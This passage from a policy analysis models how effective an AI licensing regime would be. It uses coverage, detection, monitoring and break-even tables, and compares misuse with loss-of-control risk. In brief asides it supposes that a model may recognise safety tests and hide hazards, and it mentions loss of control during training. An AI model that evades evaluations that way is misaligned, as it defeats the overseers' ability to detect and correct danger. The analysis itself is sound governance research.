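Monitoring works largely by learning from failures. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, there is nothing to learn from beforehand, and m is 0:

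E = 0.8 × [1 − (0.9 × 0.776)] − 0.03 ≈ 0.21

If the hazard is also mostly hidden during tests, d may be only 0.1. The gate effect falls to 0.056, and:

E = 0.8 × [1 − (0.9 × 0.944)] − 0.03 ≈ 0.09

The table follows 100 units of risk through the same three cases.

| | Monitoring works | No chance to learn | No chance to learn, hazard mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the license doesn't reach | 20 | 20 | 20 |
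| Risk it reaches | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Removed by induced safety | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Removed at the gate | 16.1 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
| Removed by monitoring | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the license | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total risk remaining | 67.7 | 78.9 | 91.0 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

When the hazard is mostly hidden, a tougher regulator makes little difference. Even if the regulator fixed or blocked every hazard that reviewers detected, E would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10, because reviewers detect so few. Doubling induced safety to 0.2 would raise E to 0.17. When tests are poor, a license has to work mainly by making developers more careful about hazards that nobody has found.

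Coverage is also worth less when the rest of the license works badly.

| Coverage, c | Monitoring works | No chance to learn | No chance to learn, hazard mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Raising coverage by 10 percentage points adds about 0.044 to E if monitoring works, but only 0.015 if the hazard is mostly hidden and there is no chance to learn. In the second case, a license with coverage below 20% adds more risk than it removes.

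### Plausible ranges for the inputs

The ranges below are judgments based on evidence from other industries and AI tests. They differ between misuse, in which people use a model to cause a catastrophe, and loss of control.

**Coverage.** A reactor is a large building that needs special fuel, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes that critics object that AI is harder to detect and has far more uses than nuclear technology. One of the works concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime security would not stop the key ideas of advanced AI from leaking, so rivals would remain close behind.

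A license can do less about misuse when licensed companies have only a short lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between countries, assumes that a foreign follower is six months behind. Suppose defenses against a newly dangerous capability take two years to build, and the risk is spread evenly over that time. If an equally capable model without a license becomes available after six months and every attacker switches to it, the license covers a quarter of the risk. Some attackers would not switch, and some attacks will need models that only licensed companies have, so a reasonable range for c is 0.3 to 0.8 for misuse. For loss of control it is perhaps 0.6 to 0.9, because the most capable systems are the most likely source and few companies can train them.

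**Induced safety.** Most drugs that fail for safety reasons fail before the FDA rules on them, which suggests that i is substantial for drugs. But the leading AI developers already test their models, and whatever they would do without a license doesn't count toward i. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives some evidence that legal pressure changes their behavior. As American and European compliance deadlines approached, five large developers published and updated fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

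In Gan's model, if every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, five times the assumed level, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, a relative reduction of 29 percent. The current American bills don't require this, so 0 to 0.2 is a fair range for the share of loss-of-control risk a license could remove. For misuse, 0.05 to 0.25 seems right, because developers know more about how to strengthen safeguards against it.

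For airliners, t (the share of risk that arises after the point where a license is required) is close to 1, because they endanger few people before they carry passengers. For misuse of AI models, t is perhaps 0.8 to 0.95, and most of the remaining risk is theft of the weights before release. Loss of control can begin while a developer is training or testing a model, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, so t for that risk could be from 0.3 to 0.8. Requiring the license earlier would raise t, but reviewers would then examine a less finished model, which would lower d.

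**Detection.** Tests reveal cyber skills fairly well and biological ones less directly, so d for misuse is probably between 0.4 and 0.8. For loss of control, d is probably lower than even AuditBench's best overall result of 58 percent, because a real model may recognize the tests. A range of 0.05 to 0.4 seems reasonable.

**Response.** Regulators must also act on what reviewers find. Japan's regulators knew for years that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima, and the FAA left the 737 MAX in service after the first crash. Governments do seem willing to restrict AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The June suspension of Anthropic's models also suggests this willingness.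 But neither the forecast nor the suspension shows how often a regulator would act on ambiguous test results, so r could be 0.5 to 0.9 for both kinds of catastrophe.

At the midpoints of these ranges, the gate effect is 0.37 for misuse and 0.09 for loss of control. Stricter reviews of drugs and devices were associated with about two thirds fewer severe problems, but those problems were common enough for ordinary trials to reveal many of them.

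**Monitoring.** Aircraft became safer because crashes were small enough to learn from. AI misuse may also produce incidents to learn from, such as attacks that fail or do limited damage, but these help much less once a model's weights are public. A range for m of 0.1 to 0.5 covers both hosted and published models. For loss of control, 0 to 0.3 is more realistic, because it may be impossible to stop any serious case after the first.

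A regulator could improve these odds by making small failures more informative. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations of models. Each model would then be similar enough to the last for earlier failures to provide lessons, as with stable aircraft designs. For others to learn from these failures, developers also have to report them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that limits in the law could let serious incidents go unreported.

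**Added risk.** A required test can itself cause harm, and a license can make customers careless. Hatz describes a model in which investment in safety increases danger by encouraging companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. Nobody has measured these effects for AI, and the range of 0.01 to 0.05 is little more than a guess. For drugs, much of the added risk comes from delay. Delaying an AI model could also lead to deaths by postponing medical discoveries, but the break-even calculation below counts such losses as part of the license's cost.

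| Input | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, c | 0.3–0.8 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Induced safety, i | 0.05–0.25 | 0–0.2 |
| Share of risk after the gate, t | 0.8–0.95 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Detection, d | 0.4–0.8 | 0.05–0.4 |
| Response, r | 0.5–0.9 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Monitoring, m | 0.1–0.5 | 0–0.3 |
| Added risk, a | 0.01–0.05 | 0.01–0.05 |
| **E with every input at its midpoint** | **0.31** | **0.20** |
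| E with every input at its worst | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| E with every input at its best | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst or all at their best at once. If each varies evenly and independently within its range, about nine combinations in ten give an E of roughly 0.15 to 0.5 for misuse and 0.1 to 0.3 for loss of control. The true uncertainty is wider because the inputs are probably related. A weak agency would do badly at detection, response and monitoring together.

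If misuse and loss of control each account for half of the total risk, the midpoints give a combined E of about 0.25.

### The cases for a high and a low share

Supporters of licensing can point out that a handful of companies train the most capable models, in data centers that a government can find. These companies want to keep operating, so they have reason to prepare thoroughly for a review. If a hosted model proves dangerous, the government can have it switched off within days. If c = 0.9, i = 0.3, t = 0.9, d = 0.6, r = 0.9, m = 0.5 and a = 0.02, the gate effect is 0.486 and E is 0.72.

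This result depends less on good tests than one might expect. If d is only 0.2, E is still 0.62, because most of the reduction comes from preparation and monitoring. If monitoring also removes no risk, E falls to 0.35.

A license could achieve more if it also limited how fast companies develop AI. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1 percent, an E of about 0.95. If only one company slows down, the probability falls much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't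 slow the race in Gan's model.

Most of that benefit depends on the assumption that safety research steadily makes AI less dangerous. At the speed of the race, one more month of development time lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, cutting the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. In Gan's model, a slower pace can increase the risk if safety research achieves little, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer. A license that delays only the release of finished models would also leave much of the race unchanged.

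Skeptics can reply that tests miss the worst hazards, that stolen and foreign models escape the license, and that a new agency will lack the experts or the nerve to stop a powerful company. With c = 0.4, i = 0.05, t = 0.5, d = 0.1, r = 0.5, m = 0 and a = 0.03, the gate effect is 0.025 and E is almost zero, because the license adds about as much risk as it removes.

The high case is fairly believable for misuse of hosted models, where regulators can test for the dangerous skill and developers can respond to attacks. It is much harder to believe for loss of control, because monitoring after approval would have to remove half of the remaining risk. The skeptics' assumptions fit loss of control better, though their coverage figure looks too low given how few companies can train the most capable models.

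### Why the number matters

A license is worth its cost if the expected loss it prevents is larger. The break-even probability of catastrophe is:

p = cost / (E × loss)

Suppose a license costs $10 billion a year, an invented figure that includes the value lost by delaying products, and a catastrophe kills a million people. According to Jones, American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the loss would be about $10 trillion. The table also shows the result for a catastrophe that costs $100 billion, the other threshold that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts.

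| E | Break-even probability per year, $10 trillion loss | Break-even probability per year, $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.31% (1 in 320) | 31% |
| 0.21 | 0.47% (1 in 210) | 47% |
| 0.09 | 1.1% (1 in 90) | Over 100% |

The fall in E from 0.32 to 0.09 multiplies the break-even probability by about 3.6, whatever the cost and the loss. Someone who puts the yearly risk of the larger catastrophe at 0.7 percent should support the license if E is 0.32 or 0.21, and oppose it if E is 0.09. Even if the smaller catastrophe were certain, a license with an E of 0.09 would prevent only $9 billion of expected losses a year, less than its $10 billion yearly cost.

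Anyone unsure of E should average its possible values before calculating the break-even probability. If E is equally likely to be 0.32 or 0.09, its average is about 0.21 and the break-even probability for the larger catastrophe is 0.48 percent. Averaging the two break-even probabilities instead gives 0.71 percent, which understates the license's value.

Jones's results are similarly sensitive to how much of the risk society can remove. The optimal spending in his model is 20.8 percent of GDP a year if 80 percent of the risk is removable, 5.9 percent if 20 percent is removable, and nothing if only 10 percent is removable. A license with an E of 0.1 could still be worthwhile, because it could cost far less than the programs Jones has in mind. At $10 billion a year, it would cost the United States about 0.03 percent of GDP.
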